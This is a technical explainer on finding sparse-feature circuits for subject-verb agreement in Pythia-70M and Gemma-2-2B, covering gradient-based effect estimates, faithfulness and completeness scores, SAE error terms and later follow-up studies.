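$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{ig}} = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m\,\big|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha) a_{\text{patch}}}\right) \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}), \qquad \alpha \in \{0,\ 0.1,\ \ldots,\ 0.9\}$$

In the toy case the ten points are 4.0, 3.6, 3.2 and so on down to 0.4. The slope is 1 at the eight points above 1 and 0 at the other two (0.8 and 0.4). The average slope is 0.8, and the estimate is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. It is slightly too high because the grid includes the patch end of the path and not the clean end. Running the same case backwards, from 4 to 0, shows that both methods can err in either direction:

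| | From 0 to 4 | From 4 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 3 | −3 |
| First-order estimate | 0 | −4 |
| Ten-point estimate | 3.2 | −2.8 |

In the first version of the paper, Marks and colleagues printed the formula without the 1/N. Following it literally gives 32 in the toy case instead of 3.2. The nodes would rank the same, but far more of them would pass a fixed threshold. Both versions report an 86-node circuit for agreement across a relative clause in Pythia-70M at the same threshold, so the authors seem to have corrected the formula without changing the calculation.

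Marks and colleagues compared the first-order and integrated-gradients estimates with exact patching on 30 sentences containing a relative clause. The first-order estimate was accurate for most nodes but too low in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients did much better. The circuits detect the subject's number in early layers, so the first-order estimate, though faster to compute, would tend to miss the start of the mechanism. Marks and colleagues use integrated gradients for all their agreement circuits.

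Ten points is fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. They found that 20 to 300 usually brought the total within 5% of the right value, and they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. But their paths ran from a blank input to a real one. The path between a node's values on "The teacher" and "The teachers" is presumably much shorter, so the slope has less room to change. Their check on the total would also work here. If an implementation moves all the features of one SAE and its error along the path together, their estimates should add up to the effect of patching that whole activation. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, but it is unrelated to the completeness score for circuits.

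The extra accuracy takes more computation. Two nodes can share a pass only if neither depends on the other, because changing the earlier node would change the later one. Handling the 19 SAEs of Pythia-70M one at a time, with ten points each, takes 190 forward and backward passes per sentence pair, while the first-order estimate takes three passes in total. Deeper models need more. Relevance patching, proposed in *RelP*, is a later method that aims for comparable accuracy without the extra computation.

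### Choosing the nodes

With an estimate for every node on every sentence pair, the selection is simple:

1. Average each node's estimates over the sentence pairs.
2. Keep the node if the absolute value of its average exceeds a threshold, T_N.

The code that Marks and colleagues released typically uses 100 pairs to find a circuit and separate pairs to test it. They used only verbs whose singular and plural forms are both single tokens in Pythia, so that one prediction shows which form the model prefers.

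Averaging works only because m is the preference for the verb that agrees with the subject of the patch sentence. Suppose a feature is active on plural subjects and makes plural verbs more likely. When the patch sentence is plural, the feature's activation rises, which increases the preference for the plural verb, so the effect is positive. The effect is also positive when the patch sentence is singular, because the activation falls and m is then the preference for the singular verb. If m had been log p(are) − log p(is) throughout, the two effects would have cancelled.

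Averaging effects across pairs penalises specialised features. A feature for the word "women" might have an effect of 2 on three pairs out of 100 and none on the rest. Its average effect is 0.06, so it fails a threshold of 0.1 even though it may be the main influence on the verb whenever the subject is "women". Because scores use absolute values, the circuit also includes nodes that push the model towards the wrong verb.

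Marks and colleagues set the thresholds for their published diagrams by hand, so that each diagram had few enough nodes to label. In Pythia-70M they used 0.1 for agreement across a phrase or clause and 0.2 for the other two constructions. In Gemma-2-2B they used 0.073 across a relative clause and 0.5 for the rest. Since m is a log probability difference, a node with an effect of 0.1 changes the odds between the verb forms by about 10%. The number of nodes in a diagram depends as much on the threshold as on the model, so raw counts for two constructions are comparable only if the thresholds match.

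The same feature at two token positions counts as two nodes. This makes sense for templated sentences, where each position has a fixed role. In "The girl that the teachers see", a plural-noun feature at the second token would concern the subject, while the same feature at the fifth token concerns the distractor. Adding the two together would hide whether the feature concerns the subject or the distractor, which the model has to distinguish. It would also hide how information moves between positions, since a feature that is active at the subject and again at the last token may indicate that the model has moved the information there.

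In ordinary text, the token at a given position varies from one example to the next, so Marks and colleagues add up a feature's effects over all positions before averaging across examples. If there is also no matching sentence to patch from, they estimate the effect of setting each node to zero. They use both variants for tasks other than agreement.

### Connecting the nodes

The selected nodes are still only a list. An edge from an earlier node u to a later node d should measure the part of u's effect that passes straight from one to the other. In principle, the experimenter sets u to its patched value, holds every node between the two at its clean value, notes what d becomes, and then runs the model with d at that value. In practice, Marks and colleagues estimate the result with gradients:

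$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(u \to d) = \nabla_d\, m \,\cdot\, \nabla_{u}^{\text{direct}}\, d \,\cdot\, (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

From right to left, the factors are how much u changes, how strongly d responds to u directly, and how strongly m responds to d. The second factor includes only the direct response because the graph would otherwise count effects that pass through other nodes twice. In an invented example, u rises by 2, d rises by 0.5 for each unit of u, and m rises by 0.3 for each unit of d, so the edge from u to d has a weight of 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.30. Suppose u also feeds a node k, which rises by 1 for each unit of u, and d rises by 0.4 for each unit of k. The total response of d to u is then 0.9, which would give the edge a weight of 0.54. The extra 0.24 travels through k, and k's own edges already count it.

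In the published version of their paper, Marks and colleagues isolate the direct response with stop-gradients, so that the software treats k and all other nodes in between as constants. The first version instead computed the total response and subtracted the product of the responses along the indirect path. Here that gives 0.9 − (1 × 0.4) = 0.5, the same answer. The two methods give different answers when the nodes in between affect one another, because a path through two of them is then subtracted twice. This doesn't happen in Pythia between one layer's residual stream and the next, since the attention and MLP parts of a layer run in parallel. In Gemma 2 the MLP depends on the output of attention, so stop-gradients are the safer method to copy.

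Marks and colleagues also use a shortcut when d is an SAE error node. Such a node has 512 entries, so finding how each one responds to u would take 512 backward passes. They instead use two passes, the first of which computes the gradient of m with respect to d. They then hold that gradient fixed, take its dot product with d to get a single number, and run the second pass from that number.

The edge estimates are less accurate than the node estimates because their formula uses gradients only on the clean sentence, without averaging along a path. The error is worst for a feature that is off on the clean sentence and on in the patch sentence. Small changes to earlier nodes usually leave such a feature off, so its gradient with respect to them is zero and that sentence pair gives it no incoming edges. Pairs that run in the opposite direction can supply the missing edges, but the average over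 both kinds of pair will be too small. In every agreement circuit, the edge threshold is about a tenth of the node threshold (0.01 and 0.1, for example), which makes such edges less likely to drop out entirely.

### Faithfulness and the completeness score

So far the circuit rests on estimates made one node or edge at a time. The test of the whole is an actual ablation. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and ∅ the empty circuit. For any set of nodes, m(·) is the average preference for the right verb when every node outside the set is mean-ablated. The share of the model's performance that the circuit preserves is its faithfulness:

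$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

The completeness score applies the same formula to the circuit's complement, which consists of all the nodes that are not in the circuit:

$$\text{completeness score}(C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose that the full model scores 3.0, the fully ablated model 0.2, the circuit alone 2.44, and the complement alone 0.48. Then

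$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{2.44 - 0.2}{3.0 - 0.2} = 0.80 \qquad\qquad \text{completeness score} = \frac{0.48 - 0.2}{3.0 - 0.2} = 0.10$$

Despite the name, a lower completeness score is better. The score is the fraction of the model's performance that remains when the circuit is ablated. A score of 0.10 means that the model loses 90% of its performance, so little of the mechanism lies outside the circuit. A score of 0.90 would mean that the model performs almost as well without the circuit.

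Subtracting m(∅) removes the part of the circuit's score that comes from a general bias. With every node set to its mean, the model gives the same output whatever the subject is, but its average score can still be above zero, for instance if it assigns higher probability to singular verbs and the dataset has more singular subjects than plural ones.

Each token position has its own means, so ablation preserves whatever the sentences have in common at that position. As with patching within a minimal pair, the scores therefore cover only the choice between the two verb forms, not how the model predicts that a verb comes next.

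The two scores don't have to add up to 1. In the example they add up to 0.90, which means some of the performance depends on the circuit and its complement working together. If the model has a backup for the circuit, the sum can exceed 1, since either part can perform the task without the other. Faithfulness by itself can also exceed 1 when the ablation removes nodes that favoured the wrong verb.

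Marks and colleagues compute both scores on sentence pairs that they didn't use to find the circuit. These pairs contain different words, and features in the early layers mostly respond to particular words, so a circuit found on sentences about athletes may lack the early features for secretaries. Marks and colleagues therefore score only the last two thirds of the circuit, starting at layer 2 in Pythia-70M, and run the first two layers normally with all their nodes. A faithfulness of 0.80 thus applies only to the later layers.

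Error nodes can also make a circuit look better than it is, because a single one may carry as much information as many features but counts as only one node. To see how much the scores depend on them, Marks and colleagues evaluate each feature circuit with all its error nodes, with none, and with only the attention and MLP error nodes removed. They also apply the whole procedure to neurons, which have no error term, and repeat the scoring over a range of node thresholds. This gives a curve of faithfulness against the number of nodes for each kind of circuit, so the comparison doesn't depend on a single threshold.

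## The first feature circuits: four constructions in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B

Marks and colleagues applied this method to four agreement constructions in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. In both models, a circuit of at most about 500 feature nodes preserved most of the preference for the right verb, while circuits built from neurons had to be far larger to do the same. Circuits small enough for a person to read preserved much less. The one Marks and colleagues describe in most detail, for agreement across a relative clause, kept about a fifth of the model's performance.

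### SAEs for the two models

The first version of Marks and colleagues' paper covers only Pythia-70M, with the 19 SAEs described above. The published version adds Gemma-2-2B, using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for that model. In each of the 26 layers, Marks and colleagues used one SAE for the attention, one for the MLP and one for the residual stream, for a total of 78. Gemma Scope offers several SAEs for each place, differing mainly in how many features are active on an average token, and they chose the one where that number was closest to 100. They left out the embeddings because their SAEs were experimental and had only 4,000 features.

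### Features against neurons

Marks and colleagues scored circuits of many sizes in both models. Averaged over the four constructions, the results were roughly as follows:

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature nodes that preserve most of the performance | 100 | 500 |
| Neurons that preserve half of the performance | 1,500 | 50,000 |
| Feature nodes to ablate to remove the performance | a few | a few |
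| Neurons to ablate for the same effect | hundreds | thousands |

All of these scores leave the first third of the model intact, which in Gemma means eight or nine layers.

The gap is wider in the larger model. Gemma needs about five times as many feature nodes as Pythia but 33 times as many neurons, although it has fewer than 20 times as many neurons per token. A "neuron" here is one entry in the output vector of an attention layer or MLP, or in the residual stream, much as in Finlayson and colleagues' study. The comparison leaves out the hidden units inside the MLPs, so it doesn't show that circuits built from those units would also have to be so large.

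The node counts also make the features look better than they are, because each SAE error counts as only one node. Faithfulness dropped severely when Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream's error nodes, and dropped less when they removed the attention and MLP error nodes.

The completeness scores look even better for features. Ablating only a few feature nodes eliminated the preference for the right verb, even with every SAE error left in place. But breaking a mechanism takes fewer nodes than reproducing it. If the subject's number passes along a chain of features, ablating one feature can stop it, while a working circuit needs them all. A few nodes can therefore be indispensable even though a circuit of 86 nodes reproduces only a fifth of the behaviour.

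*RelP* repeats the Pythia-70M experiment with the same SAEs on three of the constructions, leaving out simple agreement. Its method, relevance patching, replaces the gradient in the first-order estimate with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network under special rules. One of these rules treats the attention weights as constants. The results were nearly the same, with about 100 features accounting for most of the performance and roughly 1,500 neurons accounting for half of it. The gap between features and neurons therefore doesn't depend on integrated gradients, though it could still depend on the SAEs or the sentence templates, which the two papers share. Relevance patching also found somewhat more faithful neuron circuits than integrated gradients did, so inaccurate estimates of neurons' effects may partly explain why neurons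 did worse than features.

### Can people interpret the features?

A small circuit is of little use if nobody can tell what its parts do. Marks and colleagues therefore asked people to rate features and neurons from Pythia-70M. For each one, the raters saw the tokens on which it was most active, the tokens whose probabilities changed most when it was ablated, and several passages with its activity marked. They wrote a description and gave a score for interpretability from 0 to 100. The mean scores were:

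| | Random sample | Top 30 for agreement across a relative clause | Top 30 for classifying biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 32.6 | 30.2 | 36.0 |
| SAE features | 52.8 | 62.3 | 81.5 |

The biographies come from another experiment in the same paper, in which a classifier built on the model predicts a person's profession. Features scored higher than neurons in every column, and features that matter for a task scored higher than random features. But the neurons that matter most for agreement scored slightly lower than random neurons.

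These ratings have limits. Marks and colleagues call the raters crowdworkers but recruited them from an online group of machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, and they accept that a broader sample would probably have varied more. A high score means only that the rater thought there was a clear pattern, not that they identified it correctly. Raters often described a feature by topic ("text about politics") when its real pattern was grammatical ("plural nouns"). This may explain why agreement features scored almost 20 points below biography features, many of which respond to obvious things such as words about nursing. For Gemma, Marks and colleagues collected no ratings and relied on the evaluation published with Gemma Scope.

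### The circuit for agreement across a relative clause

The labelled circuit in Pythia-70M has 69 features and 17 SAE errors, for a total of 86 nodes. Slides from Marks and colleagues' conference talk give a label for each feature, using the example "The girls that the assistants hate". The nodes fall into three groups:

| Role | Main position | Layers | Features | SAE errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
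| Detect the subject's number | girls | Embeddings to 4 | 48 | 8 |
| Detect the start of a clause or phrase | that | 2 to 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Detect its end and promote a verb form | hate | 4 to 5 | 16 | 5 |

More than half of the circuit is at the subject. The earliest features there mostly respond to particular words, such as "boy", "woman" and "mother" in the embeddings and "boys", "athletes" and "doctors" in the early MLPs. Other features respond to classes of words, including "animate plural nouns" and, in later layers, "plural subjects". The model seems to detect individual words first and then detect that the subject is plural, although a few general features are present from the start.

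At "that", the labels include "relative pronouns", "prepositions and relative pronouns" and "tokens after plural nouns". Both sentences in a pair contain the same "that", so a feature that responded only to relative pronouns would have the same value in both. Its estimated effect would be zero, and it could not have entered the circuit. Features labelled as relative pronoun detectors must therefore also vary with the number of the preceding noun, although their labels omit this. This would explain how they can help carry number information as well as mark where the clause begins.

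At "hate", the last token before the predicted verb, most of the features promote either singular or plural verb forms. Others are active at the end of a plural noun phrase and promote plural verbs. "The girls that the assistants hate" is one such phrase, with "girls" as its head, so a plural verb should follow "hate". Several of these features are in the attention layers, which is consistent with attention bringing the subject's number to this position.

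Marks and colleagues describe two pathways through the circuit:

- In the general pathway, features that detect the subject's number lead to features that promote the matching verb form, whatever the construction.
- The clause-boundary pathway starts from the same number detectors but uses the features at "that" to bring the number to the end of the clause.

They identified these pathways by inspecting the graph. Its edges are gradient estimates, and the paper doesn't report ablating one pathway while leaving the other intact, so it is unknown how much of the preference each pathway accounts for. Researchers studied the Pythia-70M pathways again in 2026.

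The circuit has no labelled nodes at "the" or "assistants", the two tokens between "that" and "hate", but the model may still use the distractor "assistants". A feature for that plural noun has nearly the same value in both sentences, so patching it has almost no effect, however much it raises the probability of a plural verb. The circuit therefore shows how the subject's number reaches the verb, but not how the model avoids agreeing with the distractor. Finding that mechanism would require pairs in which the distractor changes and the subject stays the same.

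Gemma's circuit for the same construction has 223 nodes. It contains the same kinds of features, plus what Marks and colleagues call noun phrase number trackers, which they don't report in Pythia. These features detect the number of a phrase's head noun and stay active until the phrase ends. They promote the matching verb form throughout the phrase, most strongly at the last token. One of them, in the residual stream at layer 12, is active on noun phrases with a plural head, except on singular distractors inside them. It resembles the long-range number units that Lakretz and colleagues found in an LSTM.

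### Small enough to read, too small to explain the behaviour

The 86-node circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.21 in both the first version of the paper and the published one. Gemma's 223-node circuit also scores 0.21. The scores match because Marks and colleagues adjusted the threshold to get a small circuit with a faithfulness just above 0.2.

If the full model prefers the right verb by 3 units of log probability (about 20 to 1) and the fully ablated model has no preference, then 0.21 means that the circuit alone prefers the right verb by 0.63 (less than 2 to 1).

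This seems to conflict with the finding that about 100 nodes preserve most of Pythia's performance. One likely reason is that the 100-node result is an average over four constructions, and in two of them the verb directly follows its subject. In those cases the model needs no features to carry the subject's number across a clause, so fewer nodes may be enough. The two counts may also cover different layers. Many of the 86 nodes are in the embeddings and first two layers, which the scoring excludes. If the curves count only nodes in the scored layers, 100 nodes on the curve amount to a larger circuit than 86 in the diagram.

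The account of number detectors, boundary detectors and verb promoters comes from a circuit that leaves most of the behaviour unexplained. It is still informative, because the method selects the nodes with the largest estimated effects. The hundreds of nodes below the threshold may play similar roles, such as detecting other nouns, or they may do something that none of the labels describe. The diagrams don't show which, because nobody labelled the larger circuits.

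### Which constructions share features

In both models, the circuits for agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase share over 85% of their features. Many of the shared features detect the start of either structure, so "that" in "The athlete that the managers like" and "near" in "The secretaries near the cars" activate some of the same features. To choose the main verb, a model has to skip over either structure, and both models handle the two in mostly the same way. A linguist would treat them as quite different, since only the relative clause contains a verb and its subject.

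The circuits for simple agreement and agreement within a relative clause overlap less with those for longer distances, though Marks and colleagues give no percentage. In both constructions, number detectors at the subject feed directly into features that promote a verb form. These verb promoters are active on anything that predicts a particular verb form. The simple agreement circuit shares many of its number detectors and verb promoters with the longer-distance circuits. Marks and colleagues describe the circuits similarly for Pythia and Gemma.

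The feature circuits in Pythia and Gemma look more like one mechanism with an extra stage, whereas Finlayson and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 has separate mechanisms for adjacent and distant verbs. In every construction, both models represent the subject's number and promote a verb form. They add boundary features when other words come between the subject and the verb.

The overlap figures are hard to interpret because the node thresholds differed between constructions. In Pythia, the threshold was twice as high for the two constructions without intervening material, so the thresholds alone could explain some of the difference in overlap. In Gemma, it was almost seven times as high for the prepositional phrase circuit as for the relative clause circuit. The prepositional phrase circuit has only one node before layer 13, while the relative clause circuit has number detectors from layer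 0 onwards. This suggests that the prepositional phrase circuit is much smaller. If so, the 85% figure can only be the share of its features that also appear in the relative clause circuit.

Shared vocabulary could also inflate the overlap. The sentences come from one family of templates, so the constructions probably share many subject nouns. A feature for "boys" would then count as shared without being evidence about syntax. A more direct test would be to run the relative-clause circuit on sentences with prepositional phrases and measure its faithfulness. Marks and colleagues don't report this test.

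### Garden-path sentences in the same models

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, used the same SAEs to study garden-path sentences, which invite a wrong first reading. In "After the politician signed the bill", the bill seems to be what the politician signed, until a continuation such as "was" makes it the subject of a new clause. "The guitarist knew the song" is ambiguous in a similar way. In Pythia-70M, the circuit for the politician type had 65 features and a faithfulness of 3.48, and the one for the guitarist type had 155 features and a faithfulness of 0.20. Gemma's circuits had 182 and 179 features, with scores of 0.23 and 0.07. The score of 3.48 means that the circuit's preference was over three times as strong as the full model's, probably because the circuit lacked many features that favour the other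 reading. Scores close to 1 required many hundreds of features in Pythia and thousands in Gemma, so the conflict between readable and faithful circuits also arises outside agreement. Hanna and Mueller also tested their feature labels, which Marks and colleagues did not do in the same way for agreement. They switched on the features labelled as subject detectors, switched off the object detectors and adjusted those for the ends of clauses, which reversed Pythia's preferred reading of the politician type. Changing the same number of random features had no effect. Features for both readings were active at once on ambiguous sentences, which suggests that the models represent both readings. But when Gemma answered questions about the sentences' meaning, it used almost none of these features, with an overlap between circuits of 0% for one type and 0.2% for the other. Features that a model uses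 across several constructions to predict the next word may therefore matter little when it answers questions about the same sentences.

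## What the faithfulness and completeness scores leave out

Marks and colleagues' circuits reach high faithfulness only when they include the residual stream's SAE errors, which nobody can label. The circuits' scores also depend on the method used to select nodes, whether the model has backups for those nodes, and what replaces an ablated node. Later studies have tested most of these points, though some used tasks other than subject-verb agreement or did not use SAE features.

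### What the SAE errors do in Gemma-2-2B

In *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied agreement across a relative clause ("The girls that the assistants hate") in Gemma-2-2B, using the Gemma Scope SAEs. They confirmed that ablating errors in the residual stream does far more damage than ablating errors in the attention and MLP layers. Before they could study the errors, they ran into a problem with the faithfulness score.

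Kutsyk and colleagues computed faithfulness for each sentence and averaged the results. A circuit of about 1,000 nodes averaged 0.833, but many sentences scored far below 0 or far above 1. Most of these were sentences on which the full model barely preferred one verb form over the other, so the formula divided by a number close to zero. For example, if the full model scores 0.3, the fully ablated model 0.2 and the circuit 0.9, faithfulness is 7. When they kept only the sentences on which the full model's preference exceeded 4 (16,433 out of 50,538), the average fell to 0.526. The remaining scores had two peaks, with the circuit working well on about half of these sentences and failing almost completely on the rest.

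The formula in Marks and colleagues' paper divides one average by another, so a few near-ties can't inflate it in this way. But a faithfulness of 0.5 could still mean that the circuit recovers half of the preference on every sentence, or all of it on half of them. In the second case, it would be worth checking whether the circuit works only for singular or only for plural subjects, since Africa's GPT-2 circuit failed in that way.

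The error with the largest effect at "hate", the last token before the verb, is in layer 17. It feeds directly into a layer-18 feature labelled "plural subject", and the errors' effects drop sharply from layer 18 onwards. This suggested to Kutsyk and colleagues that the errors hold unfinished steps in the computation of later features. To test this, they mean-ablated the residual stream's errors at "hate" in every layer except the last two, then restored some features to their values without ablation.

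| Features restored at "hate" | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| The "plural subject" feature in layer 18 | no improvement |
| Top 25 in layer 18 | 0.6 |
| Top 25 in each of layers 18 and 19 | roughly 0.8 |
| Top 3 in each of layers 16 to 21 | about 1 |

So a small group of features can make up for the loss of nearly all the errors, although the single feature that looked most important can't. Most of what the errors contribute seems to reach the verb through features in layers 18 to 21. Ablating the errors in four consecutive layers at a time also suggests this, because it did the most damage in layers 14 to 17 and very little in any group starting at layer 18 or later.

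The restoration results are weaker evidence than they look, because the restored values come from a run with the errors in place and already contain the subject's number. Restoring them supplies that number to the model, so it doesn't show that the features could have computed it without the errors. Kutsyk and colleagues also accept that there may be a second route to the verb that runs through the errors alone.

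The contents of the errors are still unknown. Their values must depend on whether the subject is singular or plural, because otherwise swapping them between the two sentences of a pair would have no effect. Kutsyk and colleagues lean towards cross-layer superposition, the idea that a model can build up one feature in pieces over several layers, so that no single layer's SAE finds it until it is complete. A simpler explanation is that the errors contain ordinary features that the SAEs failed to learn, but the researchers find this odd because about a dozen SAEs in a row would have had to miss something as common as verb agreement. They also consider whether the errors hold remnants of mechanisms from earlier in training, but ablating the errors seems to do too much damage for that.

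To decide between these, they tried to train a crosscoder, which learns one set of features for many layers at once and should show a feature building up gradually. The training went badly, and many features never became active. They also trained probes on the errors in layer 19, using statements about cities, and could recover whether a statement was true and whether it contained "not". This shows only that errors can hold readable information, because the probes didn't test agreement.

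Keeping the error terms in a circuit leaves a gap in the middle of the explanation. In Gemma's circuit, attention moves the subject's number to the last token at about layer 16, and labelled features respond to it in layers 18 and 19. In between, the error terms carry something the model's output depends on, and the faithfulness score counts it as part of the explained mechanism.

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* points out that keeping the errors also favors bad SAEs. An SAE that reconstructs less of the activation leaves more of it in the error, which still counts as one node, so the circuit needs fewer nodes to reach the same faithfulness. An SAE that reconstructed nothing would allow a perfectly faithful circuit made up entirely of errors.

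### A learned mask instead of a threshold

The Gemma 9B study leaves out the error nodes. It can do this because it uses only four SAEs, placed in the residual stream about every ten layers. Marks and colleagues' approach would take three per layer, or 126 for this 42-layer model, and without error nodes their combined inaccuracies would nearly destroy the model's performance. Four are enough in principle because everything that later layers use has to pass through the residual stream. However, the circuit shows only which information the model needs at four depths, not how or where the model computes it.

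The study also changes how features get into the circuit. A threshold judges every feature separately, by its own estimated effect. The alternative is to learn a mask, which works roughly as follows:

1. Give every feature at every token position an adjustable weight that determines whether it keeps its own value or takes its mean.
2. Adjust all the weights together by gradient descent, so that the masked model's preference between the two verb forms matches the full model's. A penalty favours masks that keep fewer features.
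3. Gradually force the weights towards all or nothing, until each feature is either in the circuit or out of it.

Because the weights change together, a feature that duplicates another adds little and the penalty removes it, but two features that are useful only in combination can both stay.

On agreement across a relative clause ("The carpenters that the dancers praise"), the learned masks gave more faithful circuits than integrated gradients for the same number of features, but the difference was fairly small. It was much larger on a task about Python dictionaries, where circuits chosen by integrated gradients never recovered more than half the performance. The researchers also report one circuit with a faithfulness of 95% and fewer than 20 features, but they don't link that result to agreement.

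They examined an agreement circuit of 55 features more closely. A mask trained only to reproduce the model's output could select features that can produce that output but that the model doesn't normally use. To check for this, they drew five random sets of 14 features from the circuit and ablated each set both in the full model and in the circuit running alone. In many cases the remaining preference for the right verb was similar in both, as expected if the model relies on the same features. Ablating all 55 features in the full model reduced the preference to zero.

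This is the best evidence so far that a small circuit without error nodes can explain much of a model's agreement behaviour. It fits the restoration experiment, in which a few features in the right layers of Gemma-2-2B were enough. But with SAEs only every ten layers, a circuit may skip the layers where the features miss the most. The count of 55 also isn't comparable with Marks and colleagues' 223 nodes for Gemma-2-2B, which cover 78 SAEs in a different model.

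### Features that can stand in for each other

A mask that drops duplicate features gives a smaller circuit but a less complete account of the model. For example, suppose that two features at the last token, A₁ and A₂, both have the value 1 after "The keys to the cabinet" and 0 after "The key to the cabinet". A later component B reads them and promotes "are". An experimenter can test A₁ by removing it, running the model on the "keys" prompt with A₁ set to its value from the "key" prompt. The experimenter can also restore A₁ by running the model on the "key" prompt with A₁ set to its value from the "keys" prompt.

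| How B combines them | Remove one | Restore one |
|---|---|---|
| OR: min(1, A₁ + A₂) | B stays at 1 | B rises from 0 to 1 |
| AND: max(0, A₁ + A₂ − 1) | B falls from 1 to 0 | B stays at 0 |
| ADDER: A₁ + A₂ | B falls from 2 to 1 | B rises from 0 to 1 |

Suppose B depends on two features. If either feature is enough, removing them one at a time makes both look unnecessary. If B needs both, restoring one has no effect while the other is missing, so the restoration test doesn't detect either. The two tests agree only when B adds the features together.

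The names of the three cases come from *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which builds the same functions into a toy one-layer transformer. It shows that the gates affect the two scores differently. A circuit with only A₁ from an OR gate has perfect faithfulness, because A₁ alone is enough to produce the output, but the worst possible completeness score, because A₂ still produces the output when the circuit is ablated. A circuit with only A₁ from an AND gate has zero faithfulness and an ideal completeness score. So Marks and colleagues' finding that ablating a few nodes eliminates the preference for the right verb doesn't mean that those nodes make up most of the mechanism.

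How much this affects Marks and colleagues' node selection depends on their sentence pairs and on how they vary the features. If the pairs run in both directions, half of them test removal and half test restoration, so a feature in an OR or AND gate gets about half of its real effect and may fall below the threshold. Averaging the slope along a path, as integrated gradients does, doesn't help if only one feature moves at a time. In the OR case, B doesn't change anywhere along the path while A₂ stays at 1. If all the features of an SAE move together, the two features share the credit equally, but the method still misses a backup feature in another layer.

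Chen and colleagues address this by running both tests and combining the results. They tried it in GPT-2 Small with three search methods, which remove connections one by one, rank them by gradient estimates, or learn a mask. The circuit components were attention heads and MLP layers, not SAE features. One of the three tasks, called syntactic agreement, tests pronouns rather than verbs. After "Many girls insulted", the model should prefer "themselves" to "herself".

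For circuits of equal size, ablating one found with both tests damaged the model more than ablating one found by removal alone, which means fewer backups remained outside it. The improvement was largest for gradient estimates, the kind of method Marks and colleagues use. Faithfulness hardly changed for the other two search methods, as expected if the added connections were backups.

Circuits found by removal alone were also less reproducible. Chen and colleagues repeated each search with 30 random seeds and counted how many connections differed between the resulting circuits. For learned masks of 5,000 connections on the pronoun task, adding the restoration test reduced the average difference by 689 connections. When two connections can do the same job, which one the search keeps depends on where it starts.

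The Gemma 9B study also tested the stability of its masks by varying the sparsity penalty ten times. Features in the smaller circuits nearly always appeared in the larger ones too. This is reassuring about the penalty, but it is little evidence of whether another starting point would have led to other features. Ablating all 55 features left no preference, but that doesn't settle the question either. The subject's number has to pass through all four SAEs, so blocking it at one of them is enough to remove the preference, and the circuit could still be missing substitute features at the other three.

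But redundancy may not be the main part of the mechanism. Connections whose effects add up contributed much more to GPT-2's output than those in AND or OR gates. On another task, choosing which person in a sentence receives something, OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, and AND gates joined components with different ones. Nobody has sorted the features of a verb agreement circuit this way. Marks and colleagues' clause-boundary features would be a natural place to look for AND gates, since the model has to use both the subject's number and the end of the clause.

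### What an SAE spends its features on

All these methods can choose only from the features an SAE has learned. The enormous activation values that Delisle and Tan found in GPT-2 also occur in many other models, where they distort both which features the methods choose and the usual measure of an SAE's quality. They occur at a few tokens, often the first in the text, and attention heads tend to attend to those tokens.

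These values create one dominant direction, which an SAE can reconstruct in many ways. For example, if an activation is (6, 0), where the first coordinate is that direction, two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with activation 5, reconstruct it exactly because their second coordinates cancel. Removing the first feature leaves (3, −4). The large error in the second coordinate damages the model, so the feature looks important even though it represents nothing in particular. Another training run might produce features with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with activation 3.75. On tokens with these huge values, SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B used about 63 of their 64 active features to reconstruct the dominant direction.

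The dominant direction also makes the SAE's reconstruction look better than it is. Delisle and Tan's SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B captures 99.96% of the variance but misses 33% of the variance outside that direction. A similar effect may explain why Marks and colleagues' layer-2 SAE for Pythia-70M captured 96% of the variance and still raised the model's loss so much. In the middle layer of that model, Delisle and Tan found 82% of the variance along one direction. If the same were true in layer 2 and the SAE reconstructed that direction accurately, the missing 4% would be about 22% of the variance outside it.

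Delisle and Tan built 32,000 prompts for their agreement edits from ten templates, 40 subject nouns and 20 distractor nouns, with each noun in the singular and the plural. To edit "The key near the cabinet", they took new feature values from "The keys near the cabinet". For the control, they took them from "The key near the cabinets". An edit counts only if the control doesn't change the verb, which is meant to rule out features that respond to any plural noun.

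When the test leaves the SAE error in place, the control edit left the verb unchanged on at least 98% of prompts in every model. This result is uninformative for features that never flipped the verb in either condition. For Gemma-2-2B, where about 65% of edits succeeded, it is decent evidence that the chosen features track the subject and not just any noun. The control is still easy to pass, because an edit can move the model most of the way towards the wrong verb without flipping it.

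The second version edits the reconstruction and discards the error. Delisle and Tan compared the standard ranking with one that excludes features aligned with the dominant direction, and with SAEs trained after removing that direction from the activations:

| Model | Variance along one direction | Standard ranking | Aligned features excluded | Direction removed before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
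| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 56% | 56% | 64% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 77% | 77% | 75% |
| Pythia-70M | 82% | 75% | 75% | 76% |
| Pythia-160M | 93% | 0% | 16% | 18% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 96% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 32% | 30% | 32% |
| GPT-2 | 97% | 0% | 34% | 26% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | nearly 100% | 0% | 17% | 10% |

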